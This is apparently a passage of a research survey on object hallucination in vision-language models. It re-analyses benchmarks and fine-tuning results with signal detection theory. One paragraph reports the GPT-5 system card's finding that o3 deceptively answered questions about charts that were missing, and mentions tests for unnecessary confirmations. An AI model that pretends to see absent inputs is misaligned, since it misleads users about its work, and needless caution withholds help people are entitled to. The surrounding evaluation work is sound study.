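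Alongside its gains, LLaVA-1.5's score on present objects fell from 94.9% to 84.3%. The weighting made this drop larger. In a smaller experiment with 9,000 pairs, training only on pairs rated 3 gave 81.1% on false premises and 74.7% on present objects, while training only on pairs rated 2 gave 64.0% and 88.4%. Khayatan and colleagues explain that pairs rated 3 more often have a denial as the accepted answer.

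### DASH: searching for a model's systematic errors

FINER and HalluScope begin with a type of error that many models make, while *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches for the mistakes of one particular model. DASH searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web, for groups of similar images in which the model wrongly reports seeing an object. For example, the model might answer "yes" to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there is no leopard.

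The search starts with 50 queries for each object. In one version, a language model writes short descriptions of scenes that might fool a multimodal model. In the other, an image generator produces pictures designed to fool the model under test. The program adjusts the generator's input $C$, which yields the image $g(C)$, to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid g(C)) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object} \mid g(C))\big)$$

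The left-hand term is small when the multimodal model is confident that the object is in the image. The right-hand term is small when a separate object detector is confident that it isn't, which stops the program from making the left-hand term small just by drawing the object.

For each query, the program retrieves the 20 most similar real images. It keeps those that fool the model and contain no object that the detector can find. It then retrieves 50 neighbours of each remaining image to check whether the error recurs, and clusters the images that fool the model.

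Augustin and colleagues found over 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images for three models and 380 objects. Some of the associations are easy to understand, such as PaliGemma-3B reporting a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) in photographs of bare mountainsides. Others are hard to predict, such as leopards in pictures of beads. People checked 3,800 of the images found for PaliGemma and saw the object in 5.2% of them, with another 7.8% unclear. For comparison, they checked the 137 POPE questions on which PaliGemma had said "yes" and the official answer was "no", and found the object present in 25.5% of them.

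Augustin and colleagues then fine-tuned PaliGemma for five epochs with LoRA. For each object they used 200 images from the search, with the answer "No", and 400 images that contained the object, with the answer "Yes". They kept one cluster per object out of training, and accuracy on these clusters rose from 0% to 57.6%.

The starting score is zero because the search kept only images that PaliGemma had answered wrongly about, so any change in the model could only raise it. Rewording the question has a similar effect without any training. When Augustin and colleagues asked about images from the search in the form "Is leopard in the image?", which resembles a question in PaliGemma's original training, the model answered "yes" for only 31% of them. Many of these errors therefore depend on the wording as well as the image.

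DASH-B, a separate benchmark built from the search results, is a better test. It has about 1,300 images without the object in question, which two people checked, and as many with it. Both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL had wrongly answered that the object was present in all the images without it. For the training set, Augustin and colleagues kept only images for which models from these two families correctly answered "no", so the test images are harder than the training images.

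| Test | PaliGemma | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-B, accuracy | 56.4% | 68.0% |
| DASH-B, object absent | 26.4% | 45.9% |
| DASH-B, object present | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| AMBER, existence questions | 93.2% | 95.4% |
| R-Bench, relations | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| POPE | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| Two captioning tests, average score | 101.0 | 99.2 |
| Two question-answering tests, average | 70.4% | 69.5% |

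The trained model does much better on absent objects, although it still answers "yes" in more than half of those cases. The gain in overall accuracy is less certain. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the original PaliGemma scored 97.7% on the DASH-B images that contain the object, which would put its overall accuracy at 62.0%. If those figures are the right baseline, accuracy rose by 6 points rather than the 11.6 shown in the table, and the model became worse at recognising objects that are present.

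Results on ordinary photographs from three other collections suggest that fine-tuning did not make the model worse in general. Its recognition of objects present in those photographs rose from 81.1% to 85.1%. This gain depended on the choice of positive examples. In an earlier run, Augustin and colleagues had retrieved all the positive images from the web, where the object usually fills much of the picture. That version scored 77.7% on the held-out clusters, but its recognition of present objects in the three collections fell to 76.0%, mostly because it missed small objects. Replacing some of the web images with photographs from one of the three collections raised recognition to 85.1% but lowered the score on the held-out clusters to 57.6%.

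### ODE: fresh test images and training on failures

Tu, Hu and Sang (2024) generated the images for *ODE* instead of searching for them, because they wanted a test whose items no model could have seen. They built a graph of how often 337 objects from AMBER appear together, and used it to select four kinds of pairs: frequent, less frequent, random, and never seen together. An image generator then made a picture of each pair, and an object detector discarded pictures in which either object was missing. This left 808 images for the main test.

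Tu and colleagues attribute the models' lower scores on these images partly to contamination, meaning the models had seen older test images in training. But the choice of image generator also makes a large difference. On the less frequent pairs, LLaVA-1.5 answered 51.3% of questions correctly with images from one generator and 94.3% with images from another. Contamination cannot explain this gap, because both sets of images were new to the model.

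Tu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the items on which it had hallucinated, then tested it on AMBER. The images were new, but the objects came from AMBER and the questions have much the same form, so the data are evaluation-derived in relation to that test. The share of image descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while the share of the objects present that the descriptions mentioned fell only from 51.4% to 50.4%. The descriptions left out little more than before, so this is good evidence of fewer hallucinations.

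The yes/no results are much weaker evidence. Tu and colleagues calculate precision and recall for the answer "no", so recall is the share of questions whose correct answer is "no" that the model gets right. Recall on existence questions rose from 71.0% to 96.0%, but the correct answer to every existence question in AMBER is "no", so a model that always said "no" would get 100%.

On questions about attributes, recall rose from 50.7% to 90.7%, but F1 only from 64.8% to 68.0%. Tu and colleagues do not report the new precision, but it follows from the other two figures:

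$$\text{precision} = \frac{F_1 \times \text{recall}}{2 \times \text{recall} - F_1} = \frac{0.680 \times 0.907}{1.814 - 0.680} \approx 0.54$$

Before training, it was 89.8%. The original model's scores also imply that the answer to half of the attribute questions is "no". Together, these numbers imply that the trained model wrongly answered "no" to about 76% of the questions whose answer was "yes", up from 6% before training, and that its accuracy on attributes fell from 72.5% to about 57%. Answering "no" to every attribute question would give an F1 of 66.7%, almost the same as the trained model's 68.0%.

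## Whether the model sees better or only says "no" more often

After training on ODE's images, LLaVA-1.5 rejected far more false attributes, but mainly because it answered "no" to almost everything. Most results on yes/no tests are less extreme, but they can also mix two changes. The model may have become better at telling present things from absent ones, it may need stronger evidence to answer "yes", or both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, provides a separate measure of each change.

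### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose that a model turns each image and question into a single number, the strength of its evidence that the object is there. Across many questions, this number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution is centred on $d'/2$ when the object is present and on $-d'/2$ when it is absent. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a decision point $c$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the rate $H$ of "yes" answers about present objects and the rate $F$ of "yes" answers about absent ones are

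$$H = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Sensitivity is $d'$, the distance between the two distributions. Response bias is $c$, which is negative when the model leans towards "yes", positive when it leans towards "no", and zero when it favours neither. The table shows a model whose sensitivity stays at 2 while its decision point moves.

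| Decision point | "Yes", object present | "Yes", object absent | Accuracy, balanced test | Accuracy, negative questions only | F1, balanced test | Both questions of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 81.2% | 69.1% | 83.3% | 64.5% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 70.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 81.2% | 93.3% | 78.7% | 64.5% |

Moving the decision point from −0.5 to 0 halves the false "yes" answers and adds three points of accuracy on the balanced test, although the model's vision has not changed. On a test made only of negative questions, the score keeps rising as the model says "no" more often. Paired accuracy penalises a strong leaning towards either answer, but it also rises by six points between the first two rows, assuming the two answers in a pair are independent. Symmetric accuracy also penalises a model that always gives the same answer,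 but it does not separate sensitivity from a leaning towards "yes" or "no".

To separate the two changes, a reader needs both $H$ and $F$. Some papers give them directly, as recall and as the share of negative questions answered correctly. On a balanced test, they also follow from the accuracy $A$ and the share $Y$ of "yes" answers:

$$H = A + Y - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad F = Y - A + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Accuracy or F1 alone is not enough to tell whether the model sees better. Researchers who have the model's probabilities can also calculate the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of "yes" for a randomly chosen present object than for a randomly chosen absent one. This area would be 0.92 in all three rows of the table.

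Sensitivity in this sense still depends on more than vision. A model that leans towards "yes" for chairs near tables and towards "no" for chairs on beaches has a different decision point for each scene. When a test pools these scenes, the differing decision points lower the measured sensitivity. Training that made the decision point consistent would raise $d'$ even if the vision encoder passed on the same information as before.

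### Earlier experiments on this scale

Three of the fine-tuning experiments described above have enough published figures for this calculation. DASH-B appears twice because the two baselines for the original PaliGemma conflict.

| Model and training | Test | Correct "yes" | False "yes" | Sensitivity | Decision point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, weighted DPO | HalluScope, plausible absent objects | 94.9% → 84.3% | 41.5% → 18.7% | 1.85 → 1.90 | −0.71 → −0.06 |
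| PaliGemma, DASH images | DASH-B | 86.4% → 90.0% | 73.6% → 54.1% | 0.47 → 1.18 | −0.86 → −0.69 |
| PaliGemma, DASH images | DASH-B, other baseline | 97.7% → 90.0% | 73.6% → 54.1% | 1.36 → 1.18 | −1.31 → −0.69 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ODE images | AMBER, attributes | 94% → 24% | 49% → 9% | 1.6 → 0.6 | −0.8 → 1.0 |

LLaVA-1.5's 23-point gain on plausible absent objects came almost entirely from a shift in its decision point towards "no". The original model was so biased towards "yes" that moving to a neutral decision point raised its accuracy on an even mix of present and plausible absent objects from 76.7% to 82.8%. The fine-tuned model answers "yes" to fewer absent objects, but it is no better at distinguishing a cap that is in the image from one that would merely fit the scene. PaliGemma's sensitivity more than doubled relative to the lower baseline and fell relative to the higher one.

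### Decoding methods that gain by saying "yes"

A shift towards "yes" can also raise a hallucination score. Contrastive decoding, which tries to reduce hallucination without training, runs the model on the real input and again on a degraded one, such as the same image covered in noise. It then favours the answers that the degraded input makes less likely, on the theory that the degraded input brings out the model's guessing habits.

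*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested two such methods, VCD and SID, on LLaVA-1.5. VCD adds noise to the image, while SID keeps only a small set of image tokens that receive little attention. The accuracies and shares of "yes" answers are the published figures, and the last three columns are calculated from them with the formulas above.

| POPE version | Method | Accuracy | Share of "yes" | Correct "yes" | False "yes" | Sensitivity |
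|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, COCO images | Ordinary | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 |
| | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 80.2% | 4.4% | 2.55 |
| Adversarial, GQA images | Ordinary | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 |
| | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 87.7% | 27.9% | 1.75 |

On the COCO images, VCD raised accuracy while making false "yes" answers almost four times as common. Accuracy rose because the model had leaned towards "no" on these questions and VCD shifted it towards "yes". On the GQA images, the model already leaned slightly towards "yes", so the same shift lowered accuracy. Sensitivity did not rise in any of the four comparisons. Its apparent fall on COCO depends partly on the assumption that both distributions have the same spread, so it is weaker evidence than the unchanged values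 on GQA.

Yin and colleagues traced the push towards "yes" to the degraded inputs. These inputs were supposed to make the model invent objects, but LLaVA-1.5 mostly answered "no" to them, so subtracting these answers favours "yes". To show that the gains had little to do with vision, they added the instruction "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt and, in another version, changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. Both changes produced gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

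A different artefact appears when the model samples its answers according to their probabilities. Asked about a cell phone that was not in the image, LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would give the wrong answer about one time in eleven. Contrastive methods include a rule that discards improbable words, which removes "yes" here and guarantees the right answer. This rule accounts for nearly all of the reported gains under sampling, and always taking the most probable answer would give the same benefit.

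*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examines individual answers and proposes that a real remedy should make "yes" less likely on hallucinated answers without changing the true ones. It finds that contrastive decoding makes "yes" even more likely on some hallucinated answers.

### SFT and DPO on FINER's training data

Fine-tuning more often biases a model towards "no" than towards "yes". Xiao and colleagues compared SFT with DPO on InternVL-3.5-8B, training with each method on negative questions alone and on a mix of positive and negative questions. The FINER columns give paired accuracy on FINER-CompreCap. RePOPE is POPE with corrected labels, and MMStar tests general abilities.

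| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions | RePOPE | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 | 68.0 |
| SFT, negative only | 47.4 | 59.7 | 53.8 | 38.7 | 69.1 | 61.7 |
| SFT, both kinds | 37.5 | 49.5 | 55.2 | 18.9 | 92.2 | 63.3 |
| DPO, negative only | 75.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 | 29.8 | 93.1 | 68.3 |
| DPO, both kinds | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 | 68.3 |

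SFT on negative questions alone lowered the RePOPE score from 91.5 to 69.1, probably because the model became strongly biased towards "no". On an exactly balanced test, a model that never said "yes" to an absent object would score 69.1% if it answered "yes" for only 38% of the present ones. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy without the share of "yes" answers, so this is an inference. But adding positive questions to the training data raised the score to 92.2, which would be surprising if SFT had damaged the model's ability to recognise objects. The result agrees with LRV-Instruction's finding that a model needs both kinds of example.

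Even with balanced data, SFT lowered paired accuracy on objects in FINER's own test, to 37.5. A shift towards "no" can't easily explain this, since the same model did well on RePOPE. The answer format might explain it. The training answers are sentences that begin with "Yes" or "No", while FINER's test requires a single capital letter and allows at most three tokens of output. A model that had learned to answer in sentences might begin with "Yes" and get no credit. Scores also fell on MMStar, which is multiple choice too, but not on RePOPE, where the answer is "yes" or "no". This explanation is conjecture, and it can't be complete, because the score on relations rose.

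DPO could avoid some of this damage because of how its loss treats shared wording. The directions in which the two losses change the weights are

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^+), \qquad -\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^+) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^-)\right]$$

where $m = \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the progress since training began. SFT raises the probability of every word in the accepted answer, including set phrases such as "this image contains". These phrases also occur in the rejected answer, so in DPO their effects partly cancel, and training concentrates on the words that differ. DPO's push also weakens as $m$ grows.

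However, ranking alone does not stop a model from leaning towards "no". If all the questions are negative, every accepted answer starts with "No" and every rejected one with "Yes", so a model could reduce the DPO loss by favouring "No" for any image. Yet DPO on negative questions raised the RePOPE score to 93.1. The learning rate may explain part of the difference between SFT and DPO. Xiao and colleagues used 0.0001 for SFT and 0.000005 for DPO, so each SFT step could move the weights about 20 times as far. Because the two training recipes differ in learning rate as well as loss, the effect of the loss alone is still unknown.

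The POPE scores suggest that even DPO on both kinds of question made the model slightly more inclined to say "no". InternVL-3.5-8B's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.7% on the random version but rose from 85.0% to 86.6% on the adversarial version. Both versions ask the same positive questions. Unless the model began to accept more of the randomly chosen absent objects, its rate of saying "yes" to objects labelled as present fell by at least 1.2 percentage points. With RePOPE's corrected labels, accuracy rose on all three versions, including from 95.4% to 95.9% on the random one, so some of the objects that the model denied only after training were probably not in the images.

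### Masked objects and the language-modelling head

A model can detect that an object is missing and still answer that it is there. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* with a test called POPEv2. They took 500 images from COCO's training set, which many models have seen, and made a copy of each with one object covered by a black patch. They then asked models whether the object was in each image. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for 95.4% of the originals and 51.0% of the copies. Larger models were not reliably better. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL answered "yes" for 5.8% of the copies, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so for 35.8%.

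Some of these answers are more reasonable than they seem. If a black patch covers the object on a woman's lap and her hands rest as if on a keyboard, POPEv2 counts it as a hallucination to answer that a laptop is there, though a person might also guess that.

To find where the error arises, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to detect whether an object was present in ordinary images. They then tested the probes on the masked copies. Probes on the image vectors were right 100% of the time near the input and 94.9% of the time in the deepest layer, but the model's own answers were right only 80.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the bias lies mainly in the language-modelling head, the last part of the model, which converts the final internal vector into a score for each possible next token.

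The gap shows that information about the object is still present deep in the model, but it is weaker evidence of where the bias is. Training fits a probe's decision point to labelled examples, so a probe can outperform a model that has the same evidence but a poorly placed decision point. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, also place much of the problem earlier in the model. They added noise to the image information in five models, restored one internal component at a time, and measured how the answer changed. The components most active in hallucinated answers were concentrated in early layers and at the two ends of the network. Components that normally supported correct answers pushed towards the wrong one when the model hallucinated, so the error had begun before the head.

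Liu, Zhong and colleagues weakened the hallucination components, which cut false "yes" answers on POPE's adversarial version by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. Interpreting these figures also requires separating sensitivity from bias. If false "yes" answers fall while accuracy stays the same or drops, the number of present objects the model misses must rise by at least as much.

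### Retraining only the head

Li, Zhou and colleagues call their training method Obliviate. They run the model on captioning tasks from its original training data, compare the objects in its captions with the correct ones, and cut out the part of the sentence around each invented object, such as "there is a chair". Training then lowers the probability of these fragments $\delta$ while an ordinary SFT loss preserves correct answers:

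$$\min_{\theta_{\text{head}}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha \sum_{\delta} \log p(\delta \mid \text{image, instruction, preceding text})$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls the balance. It matters because a log-probability can fall without limit, so the second term alone would keep lowering it indefinitely. Training changes only the head, which contains about 2% of the weights. The data consisted of 12,000 captions with hallucinations and 36,000 other examples for LLaVA-1.5, and 2,000 and 8,000, respectively, for the other models.

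On POPEv2, training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on masked images from 49.0% to 84.2% and its F1 from 77.4 to 82.9. The table converts the results for all seven models into rates. The rates after training are calculated from the published shares of "yes" answers and scores on masked images, and the F1 values they give match the published ones.

| Model | Correct "yes" | False "yes" | Sensitivity | Decision point |
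|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% → 82.0% | 51.0% → 15.8% | 1.66 → 1.92 | −0.86 → 0.04 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% → 83.8% | 49.0% → 22.6% | 1.61 → 1.74 | −0.78 → −0.12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% → 85.8% | 33.8% → 20.0% | 1.88 → 1.91 | −0.52 → −0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4% → 91.6% | 34.2% → 29.6% | 2.00 → 1.92 | −0.59 → −0.42 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% → 92.2% | 5.8% → 8.4% | 2.77 → 2.80 | 0.19 → −0.02 |
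| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% → 92.2% | 22.2% → 9.6% | 2.54 → 2.72 | −0.50 → −0.06 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% → 85.0% | 35.8% → 9.6% | 1.97 → 2.34 | −0.62 → 0.13 |

Obliviate moved every model's decision point closer to zero, including that of Qwen2-VL-2B, which was biased towards "no" before training. Sensitivity changed much less. With 500 questions of each kind, differences in sensitivity below about 0.3 can easily be chance, so only Qwen2-VL-72B's gain stands out. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving the decision point to zero without changing sensitivity would have raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.7%. The trained model reached 83.1%, so the shift alone could account for about 70% of the gain.

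The encoder and all the layers before the head stayed frozen, so any gain in sensitivity must come from better use of information the model already had. The model's answers may be more accurate even though its visual representations are unchanged.

A habit of saying "yes" or "no" does not affect how often a model invents objects in captions. After fine-tuning, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 46.7% to 34.7%. But the training targeted the same error this test counts, and the results do not show how many real objects the captions still mention. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share barely changed, from 15.7% to 15.3%.

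Restricting training to the head seems to have helped. When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained all the weights of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, its F1 on POPEv2 fell from 81.9 to 80.4, and with LoRA it fell to 77.6. Training only the head raised it to 83.4 and took 10 GPU hours instead of 26. They suggest that unlearning in every layer disrupts how the model generates text.

### Over-rejection and honest abstention

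A model that has learned to reject false premises may over-reject, meaning that it also rejects true premises or refuses questions that the image answers. In honest abstention, the model correctly responds that the image doesn't contain the answer. A useful test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions.

HaloQuest has both, and Xiao and colleagues used it to test FINER-Tuning, whose training data did not include it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

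| Model | Visually challenging | Insufficient context | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.5 → 50.5 | 38.0 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.5 → 65.9 | 76.0 → 86.7 | 79.2 → 87.5 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 66.5 → 65.9 | 51.2 → 66.9 | 64.4 → 80.7 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 63.7 → 63.7 | 54.5 → 61.2 | 70.0 → 79.2 |

All the gains came from questions that the model should challenge or decline to answer. On the visually challenging questions, which have an answer in the image, no score changed by more than one question, so the models neither over-rejected nor got better at reading small details. They learned when to object, which improves their answers even if their vision stayed the same. Xiao and colleagues also checked for over-rejection with six general tests, and average scores rose slightly for all four models. That is weaker evidence, because several of those tests make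 the model choose from a list of answers with no option to refuse.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes training the commercial model to abstain by giving it tasks it could not complete and rewarding it for admitting this. For some tasks, OpenAI removed important content from the user's request, because earlier models had answered questions about images that were not available. To test the result, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. It classified 9% of the answers from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3.

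If a model answers a question about a missing chart, weak vision can't be the reason, so the CharXiv test isolates the habit of answering anyway. But the training tasks were built in much the same way as the test, and the improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that have no proper answer. On that benchmark, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The two models also differ in ways other than this training. A model that said every image was missing would get a perfect score on the CharXiv test, so the result needs to be read alongside a measure of how often gpt-5-thinking wrongly refuses when the image is there. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking still includes tests for the deceptive behaviours described in the GPT-5 card, and adds a category for requesting unnecessary confirmations, which is closer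 to excessive caution.

Removing the images can also show how much of a benchmark score depends on vision. The Decoder reports on a study in which models answering medical benchmarks from the text alone reached up to 99% of their accuracy with images. The researchers also removed every image from the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, and fine-tuned a text-only model with three billion parameters on the remaining text. This model scored higher on the benchmark than all the frontier models and the radiologists.

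## Whether the gains carry over to other tests and other abilities

A model can score well on a familiar benchmark without using the images, so better evidence of improvement comes from tests that differ from the training data. They can differ in four ways, from the smallest step to the largest:

- New images: the questions are of a familiar kind but concern other pictures.
- New kinds of question: a model that learned to reject absent objects now has to judge colours or relations.
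- Free description: the model writes about the whole image instead of answering a question about part of it.
- Unrelated abilities: the task, such as reading a chart, has little to do with hallucination.

If two methods start from different models, the gap between their results may come from the models alone. Researchers can see what the training did by testing the same model before and after it.

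FINER-Tuning has the widest set of results on other hallucination tests. Xiao and colleagues ran their four models on eight of them. The figures are percentages before and after training, and higher is better except in the last row.

| Test | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-3.5-8B | InternVL-3.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 88.2 → 88.8 | 86.4 → 87.2 | 88.6 → 89.4 | 89.5 → 90.2 |
| RePOPE | 92.3 → 93.2 | 92.4 → 92.8 | 91.5 → 93.1 | 91.8 → 93.6 |
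| DASH-B | 58.0 → 57.4 | 74.6 → 76.6 | 68.3 → 74.5 | 55.8 → 61.3 |
| AMBER, yes/no questions | 78.1 → 85.0 | 85.2 → 85.8 | 88.2 → 88.6 | 88.0 → 89.4 |
| CRPE, relations | 56.5 → 56.0 | 69.9 → 70.7 | 67.7 → 68.0 | 67.2 → 69.0 |
| HallusionBench | 33.0 → 36.3 | 65.4 → 68.5 | 71.0 → 73.0 | 69.5 → 71.2 |
| HaloQuest | 44.2 → 63.5 | 74.8 → 80.8 | 62.4 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 71.0 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers | 43 → 40 | 18 → 15 | 19 → 14 | 11 → 10 |

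Thirty of the 32 results improved. The other two, LLaVA-1.6 on DASH-B and CRPE, fell by about half a point. The eight tests are not fully independent, since RePOPE is a relabelled version of POPE. Many of the gains are also small. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so the last entry in the table reflects a difference of one answer.

### New images with familiar questions

Questions in POPE and DASH-B are about whether a single object is present, which makes them close to the simplest questions in FINER-Tuning's data. On POPE, all four models gained less than one point. On DASH-B, whose images fooled other models, InternVL-3.5-14B gained 5.5 points, or about 140 more correct answers. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 6.2 points. PaliGemma gained roughly as much from training on images from the DASH search, if the higher of its two baselines is right. The comparison is loose because the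 models differ, but it suggests that a model can improve on DASH-B's images without training on similar ones.

Khayatan and colleagues used training and test images that differed more sharply. They trained on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3 and tested on COCO photographs, so HalluVL-DPO's large gain on HalluScope's false premises carried over from synthetic images to real ones. They also used Antidote's CP-Bench, a test with equal numbers of false-premise and true-premise questions. The table gives results for the weighted version of HalluVL-DPO.

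| Model | False premises rejected | True premises accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.5% → 73.5% | 100% → 72.4% | 50.3% → 73.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2% → 75.0% | 88.0% → 69.6% | 53.6% → 72.3% |

A model that ignored the image would average 50% however often it objected to the premise, so both models learned to tell true premises from false ones. But they now fail to accept more than a quarter of the true ones. FINER-Tuning had no such drawback on HaloQuest's visually challenging questions. CP-Bench also resembles the data HalluVL-DPO was trained on, because Khayatan and colleagues modelled that data on Antidote's.

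On POPE, Qwen2-VL-7B hardly changed (86.9% to 87.2%), while LLaVA-1.5 fell from 87.6% to 85.7%, even though a fifth of the training mixture was POPE-style questions. The drop is consistent with LLaVA-1.5's shift towards answering "no" on HalluScope.

### New kinds of question

FINER-Tuning raised LLaVA-1.6's score on AMBER by 6.9 points. Nearly all of the gain came from questions about relations between objects, where accuracy rose from 58.7% to 78.8%. On CRPE, which also tests relations, the same model lost half a point. If it had become much better at seeing how objects relate, both scores should have risen. Its accuracy on AMBER's relation questions started close to the 50% that guessing gives on a balanced yes/no test, so correcting a bias towards one answer could account for much of the rise, but the published accuracies are not enough to tell whether it did.

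The AMBER scores for InternVL-3.5-8B need more caution. Its overall accuracy before training, 88.2%, is higher than its accuracy on any of the three parts of the test (80.4%, 88.0% and 80.1%), which is impossible for an average. The scores after training have the same problem.

HallusionBench is further from the training data, since it tests reasoning about images. All four models gained between 1.7 and 3.3 points. LLaVA-1.6 scored only 33% before training, worse than guessing on yes/no questions, so the marking program may have failed to find a "yes" or "no" in many of its replies. If so, some of its gain could come from clearer answers. The other three models started well above 50%, so their gains are better evidence of transfer.

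Khayatan and colleagues tested which training examples help with which questions. They removed one type of preference pair at a time, kept the total at 20,000 pairs, and measured how far each score fell. Removing a type mainly hurt scores on tests with similar questions. The exception was pairs about the attributes of objects that are actually in the image. Removing those lowered scores on every benchmark. For these pairs, GPT-5 mini wrote a false version of a correct answer, for example by changing the lights on some skyscrapers from blue and white to red and yellow.

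Both answers in such a pair accept that the lights exist, so a model can't learn to rank them by denying more often that things exist and has to use the colour. This may be why the pairs helped so widely, though the experiment did not test this. Pairs with the same questions helped less when their rejected answers came from false hints.

### Methods that train on judged answers

Other methods start from a model's answers rather than difficult questions. For RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF, people judged or corrected the answers, while RLAIF-V uses another model instead of people. The results of these methods show whether reducing one kind of hallucination also reduces others, although their data do not come from hallucination benchmarks.

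On FINER-CompreCap's relation questions, RLHF-V had a paired accuracy of 1.6% and LLaVA-RLHF 1.1%. Both are below the 4% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the models often gave the same kind of answer to the positive and the negative question. Xiao and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination on earlier datasets does not directly carry over to FINER. These scores only weakly support that conclusion, because the comparison has no common base model. Both methods started from 2023 models, and Xiao and colleagues do not report how those models scored before the training. LLaVA-1.6, which is newer, got only 7.6% without FINER-Tuning. RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF may therefore have improved their base models on these questions and still scored close to zero.

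The evidence on RLAIF-V is better because Xiao and colleagues also tested its base model, OmniLMM-12B.

| Test | OmniLMM-12B | With RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| HaloQuest | 39.9 | 62.4 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers | 34 | 29 |
| AMBER, yes/no questions | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| CRPE, relations | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| POPE | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| HallusionBench | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| DASH-B | 79.0 | 76.3 |
| NaturalBench | 26.9 | 19.4 |

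RLAIF-V improved the model's HaloQuest score more than FINER-Tuning ever did. On MMHal-Bench, which also uses free answers, about five fewer answers contained a hallucination. On the yes/no tests, the changes were mostly small and went in both directions, and only the loss on DASH-B is clearly more than chance. The largest loss was on NaturalBench, a general test that gives credit only when a model answers a whole group of related questions correctly. So RLAIF-V made the model's free answers more reliable but didn't make it better at checking whether an object is there.

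A second comparison covers several methods applied to the same base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. HALVA trains the model on pairs of correct and hallucinated responses, HA-DPO trains it on answers that GPT-4 has corrected, and REVERSE teaches it to mark doubtful phrases and revise them. Dashes mark results that Xiao and colleagues do not report.

| Training | POPE | AMBER, yes/no | HaloQuest | MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers |
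|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 74.7 | 22.6 | 54.0 |
| HALVA | 84.8 | 83.4 | 23.9 | 54.0 |
| HA-DPO | 86.9 | 78.1 | – | 60.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 85.2 | 76.8 | – | 32.3 |
| REVERSE | 85.9 | 74.2 | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| FINER-Tuning | 86.7 | 82.3 | 38.8 | 49.0 |

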